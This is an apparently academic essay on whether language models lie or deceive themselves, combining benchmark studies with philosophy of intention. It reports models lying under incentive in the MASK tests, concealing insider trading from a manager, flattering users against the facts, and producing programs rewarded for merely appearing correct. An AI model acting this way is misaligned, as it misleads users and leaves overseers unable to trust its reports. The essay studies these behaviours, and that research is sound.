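One way to find out what a model represents is to question it when it has no incentive to answer falsely. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MASK Benchmark* with 30 models and 1,500 examples. Each example has neutral questions about a fact and a prompt that gives the model an incentive to state a falsehood about it. They asked the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If these answers were inconsistent, they recorded the model as having no belief. Otherwise, they counted the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral ones.

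In their table of ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but not more honest. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 86.4% of the 150 cases the researchers checked.

DeepSeek-V3's guesses belong in the category of "no belief" when it gave three different birthdays. It didn't believe any one date, so none of its answers contradicted a belief about the date. If the answers departed from something the model represented, it was the model's own uncertainty, which questions about the date don't measure.

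The incentive in these examples also comes from the prompt, so a false answer may result more from the prompt than from any reward for falsehood in training. Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, tested how much a prompt can contribute in the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He put two open models in the role of a trading system that had used inside information and had to report to a manager. Some prompts gave the model an aim and a situation in which hiding the source would help. Others also told it to hide the source. That instruction raised the models' preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in Google's Gemma 4 and by 24 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. So giving the models an aim and a motive had much less effect than explicitly telling them to hide the source.

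A model may also treat the prompt as fiction. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a breach at a secure facility. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its character's posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. This is a lie by the test's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to make anyone believe it, just as an actor isn't lying to the audience. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI or AI safety researchers.

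In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it usually kept this identity even when they tried to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, it almost always gave up the roles from MASK when they told it to stop role-playing. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about which model it is, then "I am Qwen" does not contradict that belief, although it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

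Asking a second question in the same conversation avoids some of these problems but adds another. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of people who could contact one another and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. They then asked a simpler question about part of the same chain and took the answer as the model's belief. They called it "deceptive behaviour" when a model got the hard question wrong and the simple one right. They also measured whether the model's errors leaned in one direction, and took high scores on both measures as strong evidence of deception.

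Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is enough alone, but a model could score high on both without hiding anything. It might be able to follow short chains but assume that people are connected whenever a chain is too long for it. It would then wrongly accept long chains with a missing link, but correctly notice the missing link when asked about it directly. Its errors would also all go in the same direction.

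Shkolnikov raises a more general objection to using later answers as evidence of earlier beliefs. He asked the two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text before that reply was the same every time, so the model's state was also the same. But when he then asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. The model had made no secret choice and produced one only when asked. When he put a particular choice into the text beforehand, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. So the models could report an earlier choice if there was one, but a report doesn't prove that they had made a choice before the question.

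He also points out that a single false answer doesn't show which answer the model prefers, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. In one experiment, he asked the models yes-or-no questions about records he had given them. In most cases his settings ruled out the false answer. Where it remained possible, about one answer in five was false.

In the first calculation, too, the model initially agrees with the user in one reply out of five, although it favours correcting them. Those replies are not evidence that it prefers to agree. But raters reward them, and after three steps the model favours agreeing. Random departures therefore provide variation that training can turn into a settled habit.

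Researchers can avoid relying on later answers by probing the model's internal state while it produces the original one. But a probe alone isn't enough to establish what the model represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, such as a pattern of activations, from its *content*, which is what the pattern represents. A probe may find a pattern that responds to the claim about Sydney, but the pattern could mean that the claim is false, that most texts deny it, or that a correction often comes next. Agreeing with the claim would depart from what the model represents about Australia only if the pattern meant that the claim is false.

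Researchers could tell these apart by testing the model on false claims that most people believe and interfering with the pattern to see what the model does. In Pandey's silencing experiments, agreement rose sharply while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. At least for the smaller models where they worked, these experiments are better evidence than any set of questions that a model's answers depart from what it represents, because they locate a signal that is present while the model answers and that affects the answer.

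### How to tell a reason from a by-product

An answer that really does depart from what a model represents may still have no rationale. Some false statements are by-products of the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text. Suppose that a text gives the birthday of somebody about whom the model has no information. The best the model can do is give each of 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of −ln(1/365), or about 5.9. Giving one date a much higher probability would raise its average loss. If the model then generates text, it will produce one of these dates and be wrong 364 times out of 365.

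There was a reason for spreading probability across dates, since doing so lowered the loss. But nothing in pretraining scores the dates the model writes, so no reward explains why it writes a particular false date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. On their account, later rewards for guessing keep these errors from disappearing.

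*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible by-product that looks more like dishonesty. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered a question wrongly and then made a false claim to explain the answer. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models commit too strongly to their early errors.

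These figures don't show that the false explanations earned a reward. People who write down an answer usually defend it, so a habit of continuing in line with the text so far would lower the loss in the first phase of training. The habit would then have a reason, but the false explanations would be a side effect of it, just as flattened carpets are a side effect of Millikan's feet, which exist for other reasons.

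An answer has a rationale only if it persists because of its payoff, which we can test by changing the reward. If raters in the first calculation approved of agreement and correction equally, at 50% each, the gradient would be 0, and a model that started by agreeing 20% of the time would stay at 20%. This supports the claim that the 30-point gap in approval was the reason for the rise in agreement.

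The timing of the change in reward matters, however. If we wait until the model agrees 61% of the time and then equalise approval, the gradient is again 0 and the model stays at 61%. On the island where predators ignore adult birds, the broken-wing display died out because it used energy, but a network loses nothing by agreeing. A habit that is no longer rewarded may still have spread because it once was. Researchers therefore need to return to the same starting weights and train again with the new reward.

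Punishing an answer is different from removing its payoff. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which, for example, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. They measured how far the seller's statements moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth. Even with harmless-seeming instructions, the models misled their listeners in about 26% of turns. Training with a reward that penalized deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

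This shows that rewards can make deception rarer, but a penalty can also remove a trait that was only a by-product of selection. Fodor's granny never selected for elaborate roots, yet she could get rid of them by breeding only from zinnias with small roots. Abdulhai and colleagues also make the comparison with other models, which may differ in more than the reward.

The virtual shop comes closer to the right test because Liang and colleagues compared the same models before and after training for satisfaction, so they can attribute the rise in false claims to that training. But paltering also increased by 57.8%, unsupported claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. A rating applies to a whole answer, so some of these behaviours may have increased only because they came with something buyers liked. To find out which, the researchers could train the same starting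 model on pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, or let buyers rate the advice only after using the product. If false claims about features still rose when they no longer led to better ratings, they would be a by-product.

Changing the situation in which a finished model answers tests what the habit responds to. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments with the trading system, the prompt said either that the manager already knew about the inside information or that she did not. When she did not know, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

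A model that conceals more when concealment can work is sensitive to one of the conditions that make it useful to mislead people, like the bird that flutters only while the predator is looking. But this doesn't show that the model developed the habit because training rewarded it for misleading people. It could have picked up the pattern from stories about dishonest traders, without ever being rewarded for hiding anything.

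## Whose reason it is, and what an intention would add

If a chatbot agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia because agreement earned approval in training, there is a reason why it agrees. But that reason may not be the chatbot's own, whereas a flatterer who praises his boss in the hope of promotion has his own reason for doing so. Fred Dretske thought that learning, unlike evolution, can give an animal reasons of its own.

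### Dretske's case for learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asks when the meaning of an internal state helps to explain what an animal does. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on. Some state of the jay's brain already occurred whenever the jay saw orange and black wings, so in Dretske's terms the state *indicated* such wings. After the bad meal, that state makes the jay turn away, and it acquired this effect through learning because of what it indicates. Dretske therefore counts the state as a belief, and as part of the jay's own reason for turning away.

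By contrast, a moth that dives when it hears a bat, without having learned to, has no reason of its own on Dretske's view. Its ancestors survived because a state in their nervous systems indicated bats. But this moth's state makes it dive because its genes wired it that way, and it would do so even if no bat had ever come near. What the state indicates therefore doesn't explain this moth's behaviour. Dretske told Dennett that an engineer could build a machine that acquired meanings of its own by learning, but not one that had them when it was first switched on.

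Dennett replied that the same argument would work for innate traits. If trial and error during a jay's life can give an internal state a function, trial and error over many generations can do the same for the moth. He also denied that learning shows an animal what its states mean. The jay needn't understand poison any better than the cuckoo chick understands competition for food.

Dennett borrowed another objection from Fodor. Dretske's account needs a period when the state is still acquiring its meaning and a later period when the meaning is fixed, because the animal can make mistakes only in the later one. Fodor asked whether anything marks the end of the first period, as a whistle ends a practice session. Nothing marks it for a jay, but developers stop training a chatbot and release it, although they may train it again later.

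### Whether training is more like a lifetime or an ancestry

The Law of Effect says that actions followed by reward are repeated. In a 1974 talk, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", Dennett argued that any complete psychology must use some version of it. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, explains that Dennett saw the law as one case of generating and testing options, a pattern he thought must underlie every adaptive improvement. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Skinner stressed that learning from consequences itself evolved by natural selection but works on a very different timescale. If the timescale is the only relevant difference, Dretske's line between the jay and the moth looks hard to defend.

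Dennett later classified creatures by how they carry out the pattern. *Darwinian* creatures adapt only through mutation and selection, *Skinnerian* creatures also learn from the results of what they do, and *Popperian* creatures can try out an action internally before they risk it. Godfrey-Smith adds *Humean* creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Even a worm with 302 neurons can learn this way, and surveys have found this kind of learning in far more kinds of animal than learning from reward.

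Training a language model to predict text roughly matches Humean learning, and training it by reinforcement roughly matches Skinnerian learning. Biologists find the two kinds hard to separate in animals, because an animal that repeats a rewarded act may have learned only that the act predicts food. They are easier to separate in a network, because engineers write a different update rule for each.

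Both kinds of training change one set of weights, which resembles learning within a lifetime. But after release, each conversation usually starts from the same weights, unchanged by earlier conversations. The habit of agreeing is therefore already present when each conversation begins, like the cuckoo chick's tendency to push eggs out of the nest.

Training still seems more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. Some people with severe amnesia can learn a skill, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, without remembering practising it. The skill is theirs because the practice changed the brain they now use. Similarly, the chatbot answers with the weights that training changed, or an exact copy of them, whereas a cuckoo chick grows a new body from inherited genes.

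If training is like learning, Dretske's account may give the chatbot a limited reason of its own. In the Llama model that Chen and colleagues studied, an internal state that carries the user's opinion biases the answer. If training gave that state its influence because it indicated what the user thought, the chatbot's own reason for agreeing is roughly that the user holds that opinion. The chatbot need not represent that agreement won more approval than correction, just as the jay can recognise a monarch without knowing why it is better to avoid it.

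### Whether selection explains what an individual is like

Dretske's contrast between the moth and the jay depends on what selection can explain about an individual. In Sober's well-known example, a classroom admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why any particular child does. To explain that, we need to know how she learned to read.

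Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, uses this point against Dennett. The dispute is about *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which does not require an intention. John Searle holds that a computer's states are about things only because of what its programmers intended, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. Dennett accepts this but says that ours is derived too, from natural selection. For that to be true, selection must at least help explain why our minds are as they are.

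Sober argues that selection only removes individuals. Suppose an animal has two young, and a mutation gives the daughter a useful trait that the son lacks. The son dies, and the daughter passes the trait to her own child. That child has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it.

Karen Neander answers that selection is *cumulative*. By making one trait common, it changes which combinations of traits are likely to arise next. If a million birds are born in each generation, a hundred of them with trait A, and a further mutation B occurs once in every million births, a bird with both traits will arise by mutation about once in 10,000 generations. If selection has spread A to every bird, one will arise about once a generation. So selection can help to explain why there are birds with both. Sober's side can reply that this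 explains why such a bird exists, but not why that particular bird has A and B. Nanay thinks Neander's side looks "rather shaky" after Sober's later arguments, though he has defended a version of it himself for cases in which resources are limited. He concludes that Dennett relies on a claim that many philosophers of biology reject.

This objection does not hold for a network trained by gradient descent. In the calculation with the raters, the model would not have started agreeing more often if both replies had earned equal approval. Its own weights changed, so the difference in approval explains why *this* model agrees, much as lessons explain why a particular child can read. Lowering the probability of correcting the user also raised the probability of agreeing, because those were the only two replies.

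Sober's point still applies when developers select among finished models. If a company trains ten models and releases the one that users like best, the company's choice explains why the public gets a model that flatters, but not why that model flatters. We have to look at how the model was trained to explain that.

Nanay thinks Dennett faces another problem even if selection does explain individual traits. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed that very corkscrew to do so, but my heart has its function because selection favoured *other* hearts, those of my ancestors. We therefore need to know what makes my heart the same type as theirs. Shape can't settle this, because fish and mammals have differently built hearts, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Using function would be circular, since function is what the account is supposed to explain. Shared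 descent fails because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg descend from the same limb but are different types of trait. Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because how recent they must be depends on what selection favoured the trait for, so this answer also relies on function.

A trained network avoids most of this. As with the corkscrew, the network that answers now is the same one that was rewarded in training, and anyone can check that a copy is exact by comparing the weights. We still have to say which answers belong to the same habit, and a case like the eagle's wing arises when another company trains the weights further for a different purpose. Nanay also assumed that a programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer is supposed to do. This works for a calculator, but nobody designed the chatbot to agree that Sydney is the capital.

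### What an intention requires

Engineers write the loss or reward into the program, so training, unlike natural selection, has an explicit aim that guides it. Whether that aim amounts to an intention depends on what else an intention needs.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) holds that we act intentionally when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for our reason for acting, applies to what we do. It doesn't apply if we can truthfully say that we didn't know we were doing it. A developer can explain why she rewards answers that raters like. If someone asks why she is teaching the model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she may truthfully reply that she didn't know she was. On Anscombe's account, she isn't doing it intentionally, and the training program can't answer either "Why?" question.

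The chatbot can produce an answer if we ask why it agreed. But Anscombe thinks people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves, and a model's answer may not express such knowledge. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models named a secret choice they had never made. A chatbot could invent a reason in the same way.

Donald Davidson's account, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), requires a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind, which together cause the action. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. He turns on the light intentionally because he wants light and believes the switch will provide it. He has no belief about the prowler, so alerting him isn't intentional.

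In training, the written reward might replace the attitude, but something would also have to replace the belief that agreeing earns approval. The best candidate is the gradient, since it gives information about means to an end. But that information is about how to adjust weights, while the belief that would explain the answer is about what to say. The gradient contains nothing about users or agreement, and in the simplest version of training the program discards it after each step.

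Bratman's account adds planning, so an intention to visit one's sister on Friday leads to a sequence of steps. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that such sequences are a problem for Dretske even if he is right about single acts, because some steps make sense only if the goal will be reached. For example, buying her a present is pointless unless the visit will take place.

Gradient descent doesn't plan in this way. Suppose a network is at the bottom of a valley where the loss is 2, and a deeper valley, where the loss is 0, lies beyond a ridge where the loss is 3. Someone who intended to reach 0 could accept a temporary rise. Plain gradient descent stays where it is, because every small step would raise the loss. Random batches or momentum might carry the network over the ridge, but not *in order to* reach the other side. Engineers may add them for that purpose, but then the plan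 belongs to the engineers.

### Whether the process itself has purposes

Dennett could object that these standards are too high, since he thinks our own purposes come from a process that doesn't meet them. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her capsule. The robot has to find energy, escape danger and perhaps bargain with other robots, so it forms its own goals, some of which may go against her interests. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are still only derived from hers, then ours are derived from natural selection, which built our bodies as survival machines for genes. He concludes that natural selection has purposes, though it represents none of them.

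Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replies that people attributed beliefs and desires to animals long before anyone had a theory of evolution. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes catches a bit of bark instead. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we can say it wanted a fly and made a mistake. To say this, we need to know how it behaves in various surroundings, but not what its ancestors gained from snapping.

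Bennett holds that intentionality requires at least that a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that A is the way to get G. He says that a thermostat has this bare structure, while Dennett's coin-operated drinks machine doesn't, because it does nothing to bring in coins. But before we are entitled to explain a thing's behaviour by beliefs and desires, it must also meet a *unity condition*, which requires the beliefs and desires to bring together behaviour that has no simpler description in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the movement. If it gets food by digging, climbing or swimming, as the situation requires, the movements may have only their result in common.

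Gradient descent fails this condition for much the same reason as the thermostat. It applies one rule at every step, so the rule already explains each change, and saying that the program wants a low loss adds nothing. The network it produces could still meet the condition, because the network's behavior may be much more varied than that of the training procedure.

Dennett denies that the condition draws a firm line, since what one theorist sees as a unifying concept another may see as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. This doubt is fair for animals we have observed only briefly. But we can often reduce it by testing the animal in new situations where none of its old reflexes would get it food, because we can't predict from a list of those reflexes what it will do there.

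*Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) raises another objection. If natural selection had beliefs, it should sometimes be wrong. Lightning might kill the birds with the best eyesight, so that selection seemed to "believe" that poor eyesight was better, but over many generations such accidents almost always even out. We therefore never need to say that selection favoured a trait because it wrongly thought the trait was useful. The trait's usefulness explains as much as a belief about it would.

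Training also makes mistakes of this kind. If raters judge one reply of each kind at the earlier approval rates (80% for agreement and 50% for correction), there is a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance that they approve only of the correction, which would push the model the wrong way. With a hundred replies of each kind, the chance that correction wins more approval is about one in a million. A single batch can therefore push the model the wrong way, but the general tendency to agree follows the raters' actual preferences, and we can explain that tendency without supposing that the program believes anything about those preferences.

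Von Bülow proposes a simpler *selection stance*, in which we ask only what quality a process favours and which other qualities promote it. The stance applies to genetic algorithms and to learning from rewards, and it fits training well, where reward is the quality favoured and agreement promotes it. It may be too permissive, since von Bülow suggests that even the increase of entropy in physics could qualify. But he argues convincingly that rationales can be real without natural selection having appreciated them, because it is enough that someone *could* recognise and use them. If so, Dennett can keep free-floating rationales and give up the idea that natural selection has anything like a mind.

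### How much deception can do without intention

Biologists have a definition of deception that doesn't mention intentions, set out in William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). Roughly, an animal deceives another if what its signal usually means is false this time, the other responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and the response benefits the signaller. For example, males of some firefly species flash to find mates, and a female of another genus, *Photuris*, gives the reply that a female of their own species would give. She then eats the males that come to her.

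This is enough to work out when the trick should succeed. Suppose a male gains 1 unit of reproductive success from approaching a real mate and loses 9 from approaching a predator. If a share f of replies are false, his average gain from approaching is (1 − f) − 9f = 1 − 10f, which is positive only while fewer than 10% of replies are false. Above that share, selection will favour males that ignore such flashes, and the trick will stop working. None of this depends on whether the female understands what she is doing.

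We can describe a chatbot's effect on its users in the same way. Suppose it agrees with 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a user thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. If the chatbot agrees, the user should raise this to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If training has increased agreement with false claims to 61%, the user should raise it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.61), which is also about 61%. A user who doesn't know about the change will be too confident, whatever happens inside the model.

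But a misleading signal is functional deception only if it exists *because* misleading was advantageous. Some raters may know that Sydney isn't the capital and still reward agreement because they like a friendly tone. The chatbot hasn't deceived them, so if the habit came only from raters like these, misleading later users is a by-product. If only raters who don't know better reward agreement, they do so partly because they are misled. The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues are a clearer case. People approved of partly wrong programs because they had missed the faults, so the programs were rewarded for appearing correct.

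We can therefore use the concept of functional deception to explain why a habit spread, whom it harms and which change in the reward would make it rarer. We can't use it to predict whether a model would find a new way to mislead someone if the old one stopped working, because that depends on whether the model has an aim it can pursue by different means.

### What would make the aim the model's own

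A free-floating reason would become a chatbot's own intention only if the chatbot represented an aim and that representation guided what it said. The aim might be to win a particular user's approval or to make her believe something false. A chatbot could have the first aim without the second, just as a flatterer may want to please people without caring whether they believe him.

The internal states in the studies of sycophancy don't yet show this. Pandey found a signal that a statement is false, and Chen and colleagues traced a representation of the user's opinion. Both are about how things are, and a model could use both without representing anything it is trying to achieve.

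Bennett's approach suggests a test. Suppose a user says she is tired of flattery and will give a bad rating to any assistant that agrees with her when she is wrong. She then claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model with only a habit of agreeing would agree, whereas one that aimed at her approval and believed her warning would correct her. The second model should also adapt its methods in other situations, such as by criticising her essay if that is what she seems to want. One correction would prove little, since the model may have just followed an instruction. The evidence would be stronger if the model pursued approval in many unfamiliar situations where no single rule about wording predicted its behaviour.

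Researchers would also need to find a state that represents the aim and interfere with it. If they weakened a representation of winning approval, flattery and strategic criticism should both become rarer, while the model's knowledge of capitals stayed the same. The probe that Baez and colleagues trained on factual sycophancy did poorly on sycophancy about opinions in a Llama model. That result doesn't support the idea of one shared aim in that model, but it doesn't rule it out, because the probe may have detected something specific to facts.

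The representation would have to guide the answer, not just cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by letting go, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Similarly, a representation of approval might make a model agree only because it makes all positive words more likely. If the representation guided the answer, the model would choose whichever answer it represented as likely to win approval, even when that was a blunt "no".

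Models that write out their reasoning before they answer could do this more openly. Like Dennett's Popperian creatures, they can consider several replies and drop those that seem likely to fail. If such a model regularly rejected accurate drafts because it judged that the user would dislike them, and changing that judgement changed its answer, it would be much harder to deny that the model intended to please. The written reasoning alone would not be enough evidence, because it might not have produced the answer.

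There could be a reason for training to produce such an aim. Suppose three quarters of users approve of agreement 80% of the time, and the rest approve of agreement 30% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. A model that always agrees gets 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5% approval. A model that aims at approval and can tell the two groups apart gets 80%. Training could therefore favour the second model, if one arose, without anyone having represented this advantage. The intention to please a user by flattering her would be the model's own, but the reason it had that aim would still be free-floating. Similarly, a man who crosses town for a sandwich intends to eat, but he may not know why natural selection gave him an appetite.

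## Whether a reason without an intention can satisfy the intent clause of self-deception

There may be an evolutionary reason for beliefs like that of the father in the burglary case, who convinced himself that his son was innocent. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others: someone who believes his own falsehood doesn't give himself away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) discusses this proposal without endorsing it. If Trivers is right, the father's bias has a free-floating rationale. Intentionalists think that self-deception requires an intention, so the question is whether this rationale could count as an intention or replace one.

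### What a self-deceiver has to intend

*Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem* (Jurjako 2013) quotes Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test he has already failed twice. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. That thought is painful, so he has a motive for making himself believe he will pass.

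On Davidson's account, Carlos deceives himself if the thought that he will probably fail moves him to do something with the intention of making himself believe the opposite, and he comes to believe it as a result. Deliberately turning away from the evidence would be enough. Davidson also requires that the original thought exist alongside the belief it produces. David Pears, another intentionalist, places the intention in a part of the mind that is its own centre of agency.

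William Talbott denies that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. In his commentary on Mele's article, he argues that they intend to bias their own thinking in favour of a belief, because they want to hold it whether or not it is true. Suppose the father rates believing in his son's innocence at 10 if it is true and 6 if it is false. He rates not believing in it at 2 if his son is guilty and 0 if his son is innocent. If the chance of innocence is 20%, the average values are

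- believing: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8
- not believing: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6

With these numbers, believing is better for the father at any probability, because even a false belief (6) is better for him than the best outcome without the belief (2). Talbott concludes that people with such preferences would at least try to bias their thinking if they had the choice. But the gap between 6.8 and 1.6 exists whether or not the father has noticed it, so it could be a reason for his bias that he doesn't represent.

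José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three intentions that an intentionalist might require. Scott-Kakures (2012), in *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?*, quotes them in ascending order of strength. Applied to Carlos, they are:

- to bring it about that he believes he will pass
- to bring it about that he believes he will pass, although he thinks this is false
- to bring it about that he has a false belief about the test.

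A person can think a belief false and still set out to acquire it for the comfort it gives, without wanting it to be false. Bermúdez requires only the weakest intention, as long as the person would not have acquired the belief without it. On that account, Carlos might begin with no opinion about his chances.

### Why such an intention seems to defeat itself

The dynamic paradox has four steps:

1. A person who does something intentionally knows that he is doing it.
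2. Self-deceivers intentionally make themselves believe something false.
3. So they know that what they are making themselves believe is false.
4. Nobody can come to believe something while knowing that it is false.

Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, illustrates step 1 with a cook who adds sugar to soup, thinking it is salt. She doesn't add sugar intentionally, because she doesn't know she is adding it. If step 1 is true, most methods of deceiving other people won't work on oneself. A father who intentionally collected only the evidence in his son's favour would know that he had left out the rest, and so would know how little his collection proved.

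Lynch thinks controlling attention is the most promising method. A goalkeeper who has let in several easy shots could keep his mind off them and dwell on his few good performances until he forgot the bad ones and believed he was a good goalkeeper. Even this is difficult, because he has to recognise the thoughts he wants to avoid.

Bermúdez rejects step 1 as highly implausible. He adds that the weakest intention on his list isn't self-defeating, even if the person remembers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unbeliever who reads Pascal, decides that belief in God would be prudent, and sets out to acquire it. Once she believes, she can remember her plan and think that God's grace led her to the truth by a misguided path.

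Other intentionalists separate the deceiver from the deceived in time. Mele describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Weeks later, having forgotten the prank, he reads the entry and believes it. In Scott-Kakures's more elaborate case, Sammy, a mathematician with a family history of early Alzheimer's disease, fills notebooks with imaginary friendships and love affairs, and arranges for a trustee to deliver them when he is likely to believe them. As an old man, he does believe them, and is delighted to have had so many friends.

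Philosophers disagree about whether such people deceive themselves in the relevant sense. Davidson thinks these cases are not pure self-deception, because the intention that produced the belief doesn't sustain it. Brian McLaughlin points out that the belief, unlike a self-deceiver's, fits the evidence the person now has. Scott-Kakures shows that the delay alone doesn't rule out self-deception in this sense. A golfer sinks a putt even though her contribution ends when she strikes the ball, and a liar can deceive someone who comes to believe the lie only after the liar has died. Scott-Kakures nevertheless concludes that people like Sammy deceive themselves unintentionally.

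The father hasn't forged a diary or forgotten what the neighbour said. Intentionalists more often explain cases like his by dividing the mind. Amélie Rorty's version has a relatively independent subagent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson needs only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart. It is easier to see how a more independent part could hide a plan, but less clear that anyone has then deceived *himself*. Mele raises this question about multiple personality, where one personality deceiving another looks more like deception between two people. Talbott accepts only "innocent" divisions, which we already need to explain behaviour that involves no self-deception.

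Mele argues that we have no good reason to suppose that ordinary self-deceivers have a hidden intention to deceive themselves, because their desires can bias how they treat evidence without one. He doesn't deny that someone could have such an intention.

### Four conditions

Despite their differences, these versions have a common core, which we can break into four conditions.

- *Existence*: there is an intention.
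- *Identity*: the one who has the intention is the one who ends up with the belief.
- *Object*: the intention is to affect that person's own belief.
- *Guidance*: the intention guides how the person acquires the belief.

If the son's lawyer misled the father, the identity condition would fail, because the lawyer, not the father, would have the intention to affect the father's belief. It is less clear whether Pears's version meets this condition, since only a part of the person has the intention. Talbott's version meets the object condition, because the father would be biasing his own thinking in favour of a belief.

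Mele's example of Beth shows why the object condition matters. Beth is twelve and her father has recently died. She enjoys looking at photographs of the two of them playing, and she deliberately avoids thinking about the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. This leads her to believe falsely that he loved her more than anyone else. Her intentions helped to produce the belief, but she intended to look at the photographs and avoid the memories, not to change what she believed.

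The guidance condition rules out beliefs acquired by lucky accident. Jurjako imagines a mother who wants to believe that her son is innocent and goes looking for evidence. She slips on a wet floor, hits her head, and wakes up believing he is innocent. Even if she had intended to acquire this belief, her intention would have led to it only through the fall and wouldn't have guided how she acquired it.

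### Four candidates

We can now apply the intent clause to the chatbot that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia although it represents the claim as false. The table covers the training process, the model with a reason it doesn't represent, the model with a learned reason in Dretske's sense (an internal state affects behaviour because of what it indicates), and the process and model as one system.

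| Candidate | Existence | Identity | Object | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | No. It has only a reward that engineers wrote | No. It has no beliefs of its own | No. The reward is for answers | No. It shapes the weights, but without an intention |
| Model with an unrepresented reason | No. Nobody represents the reason | No. Nobody intends the result | No. The reason is that agreement wins approval | No. The model doesn't use the reason to choose its answer |
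| Model with a learned reason | No. The state indicates the user's opinion and sets no aim | Partly. The state belongs to the model but isn't an intention | No. The state is about the user's opinion | Partly. The state guides the answer, not the acquisition of a belief |
| Process and model together | No. Neither part has an intention to contribute | Only if we stipulate that they are one agent | No. The reward is still for answers | No. Training shapes the model, but without an intention |

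The developers have intentions, so they would meet the existence condition, but they would fail the identity condition because they are distinct from the model. They also typically intend to make the model useful, not to give it false beliefs.

The combined system looks the most promising because it resembles a divided mind, with training as the deceiving part and the model as the deceived part. It also resembles Sammy's case, because an earlier event causes later false statements. But Sammy intended to hold his later belief, and he is the same person throughout. If we could satisfy the identity condition just by treating two things as one system, a swindler and his victim would satisfy it too, and every fraud would be self-deception. We would need some independent sign that training and the model form a single agent, such as aims and beliefs that both use.

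A model that an engineer had trained to represent and pursue users' approval would do better in the first column. It would still fail the object condition, because its aim would be to please users and the clause requires an aim to change its own representations.

### What training would have to change

All four candidates have a more basic problem. If the model still accurately represents that Sydney isn't the capital, it hasn't been deceived about that. The user may end up with a false belief, but the model is more like a flatterer who knows the truth.

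Some philosophers would resist this conclusion. Robert Audi, in another commentary on Mele's article, holds that self-deceivers ordinarily avow one thing while knowing, or at least truly believing, the opposite. This is closer to the chatbot's condition. But we would still have to show that the chatbot's answer is an avowal and not just a sentence that training made likely. The intent clause would also need rewording, because it requires an intention to produce a *belief*, and on Audi's account the self-deceiver may never acquire the belief he avows.

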